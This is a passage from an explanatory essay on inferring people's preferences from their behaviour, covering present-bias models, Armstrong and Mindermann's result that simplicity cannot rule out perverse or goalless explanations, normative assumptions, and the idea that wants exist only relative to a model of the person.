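In another example, someone eats doughnuts on two days out of three and goes to the cafe once, by the longer route. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe, whereas a model without present bias infers a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues asked 50 people the same question, and 54 percent said the cafe. This is close to the program's figure but also close to half, so it is weak evidence that people reason as the program does.

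The other experiments by Evans and colleagues are more convincing. When they told people that Alice knew about all the shops and showed them two earlier trips that suggested she preferred the cafe, people rated temptation as the best explanation of her detour. When people wrote their own explanations without this background, they more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference for one of the shops. The program gave its highest scores to the same three kinds of explanation. But agreement with people's guesses doesn't prove that the program found anyone's real wants, since Alice is imaginary and has none to check against. Evans and colleagues say that researchers need a better standard than human judgment.

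### One cup of coffee, three explanations

Evans and colleagues' program allows α only values of 0 or more, which rules out the possibility that Alice hates the cafe and is trying to make herself miserable. If α could be negative, changing the sign of both α and every utility would leave α × expected utility the same, so someone who loves the cafe and has an α of 2 would behave exactly like someone who hates it and has an α of −2.

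Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. Behaviour depends on both a goal and a way of pursuing it, so observing behaviour tells us only which pairs of the two would produce it. Suppose an agent takes coffee whenever we offer it coffee or tea. At least three explanations fit:

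| Agent | Utility of coffee | Utility of tea | How it chooses | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest utility | Coffee |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest utility | Coffee |
| No goal | None | None | Always takes coffee | Coffee |

If R is the rational agent's goal, the perverse agent's goal is −R. Offering more drinks won't distinguish the three agents, because we can reverse the perverse agent's utility for each new drink and add rules to the third agent's list. Hypothetical offers won't help either, since all three agents would make the same choices.

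Choosing the simplest of the explanations that fit the data equally well, as scientists often do, would not rule out the perverse agent or the agent with no goal. We can measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. The programs for the rational and perverse agents differ by only a couple of minus signs, so they are almost equally long. The agent with no goal is at least as simple, because its program only has to produce the behaviour, and any other explanation has to contain enough information to do that too.

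The sensible explanation may even be longer than the others. To describe the smoker as someone who wants to stop but has cravings, we must say which parts of her behaviour come from her wants and which from her cravings. This distinction doesn't improve our predictions if the program for an agent with no goal already reproduces everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some absurd explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation can be, and argue less formally that the sensible one is probably more complex.

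The result is compatible with our knowing what people want, but it shows that we must rely on assumptions we can't get from their behaviour. Nobody who sees a woman take coffee every morning suspects that she hates it and is choosing perversely, yet her behaviour alone doesn't rule this out. The defining version of the hypothetical-choice model rules out the perverse agent, but only by also ruling out a smoker who acts against her wants. The revealing version allows for both, so we need some other way to tell them apart.

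### What else could we assume?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need what they call normative assumptions, which we can't derive from observation alone. We might assume that people usually regret acts that went against their wants. The smoker's regret would then count as evidence that her craving was a mistake. We might also assume that people are mostly honest about what they want. Without such assumptions, regret and speech are just more behaviour to explain, and a perverse agent could regret every success and lie about its goals.

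In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried two other assumptions. One is that people have the same biases in different tasks, and that we already know their goals in some of them. If we know that Ruth wanted to finish her tax return by Friday, and she put it off until Sunday, we can learn how she procrastinates and allow for it when we infer how much she wants to go to the gym. The other is that people are close to rational, so a program can start with a rational agent and learn the exceptions. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but it required a flexible planning program whose errors outweighed the benefit.

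The assumption about tasks also relies on already knowing some of Ruth's goals. We probably know about the tax return because she told us, or because most people want to avoid a fine. It is reasonable to infer one want from another in this way, but that doesn't explain how we came to know the first.

We could also look inside the agent, but her brain's calculations alone may not show what she wants. If the coffee drinker's brain calculated a number for each drink and chose the drink with the larger number, she would seem to be the rational agent. But a brain that calculated the opposite numbers and chose the smaller would make the same choices, and it isn't obvious that its owner would want something different. To decide whether larger or smaller numbers indicate a stronger want, we would have to see what else the numbers affect, such as whether she is pleased when the coffee arrives. We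 would expect such evidence if wanting is a group of dispositions to choose, feel and notice, but using it requires us to assume that people are pleased when they get what they want.

### No privileged set of wants

A more radical response is that people have wants only relative to a model of them, and that no model is the one true account of what they want.

This seems right for simple machines. Suppose a small robot has two light sensors and steers towards whichever side is brighter. In a room with one lamp, we can predict where it will go by saying it wants to reach the lamp. If we hang up a mirror, it may drive towards the reflection, so it is better to say it wants light. If we tape a torch over its left sensor, it drives in circles, and it is easier to describe the wiring than to talk about wants. Once we know how the robot works, there is no further fact about whether it really wanted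 the lamp or the light.

People are more complicated, but we can describe them in several ways too. We could say that Ruth wants to be fit but is weak-willed on Fridays, or that she wants different things on different days. A friend deciding whether to push her to go to the gym may find the first description more useful, while an economist predicting Friday's attendance may prefer the second. We could also describe her brain cells without mentioning wants.

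This doesn't make wants arbitrary, since some models are much better than others. If we said that Ruth wanted to avoid being healthy at all costs, we would have to explain why she joined a gym. On this view she can also be wrong about what she wants, because the model she uses for herself may predict her choices badly. But if two models fit her equally well, there is no answer to which one gives her real wants. Someone who wants to help her has to decide which model to use, and may reasonably start with the one she uses herself. However, she probably has several, and the one she uses may change from day to day.

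Ruth asks herself what she really wants, which the robot never does because nothing in its circuits represents its wants. Her answer can affect whether she goes to the gym, so a model of her that leaves out the question will sometimes get her behaviour wrong.
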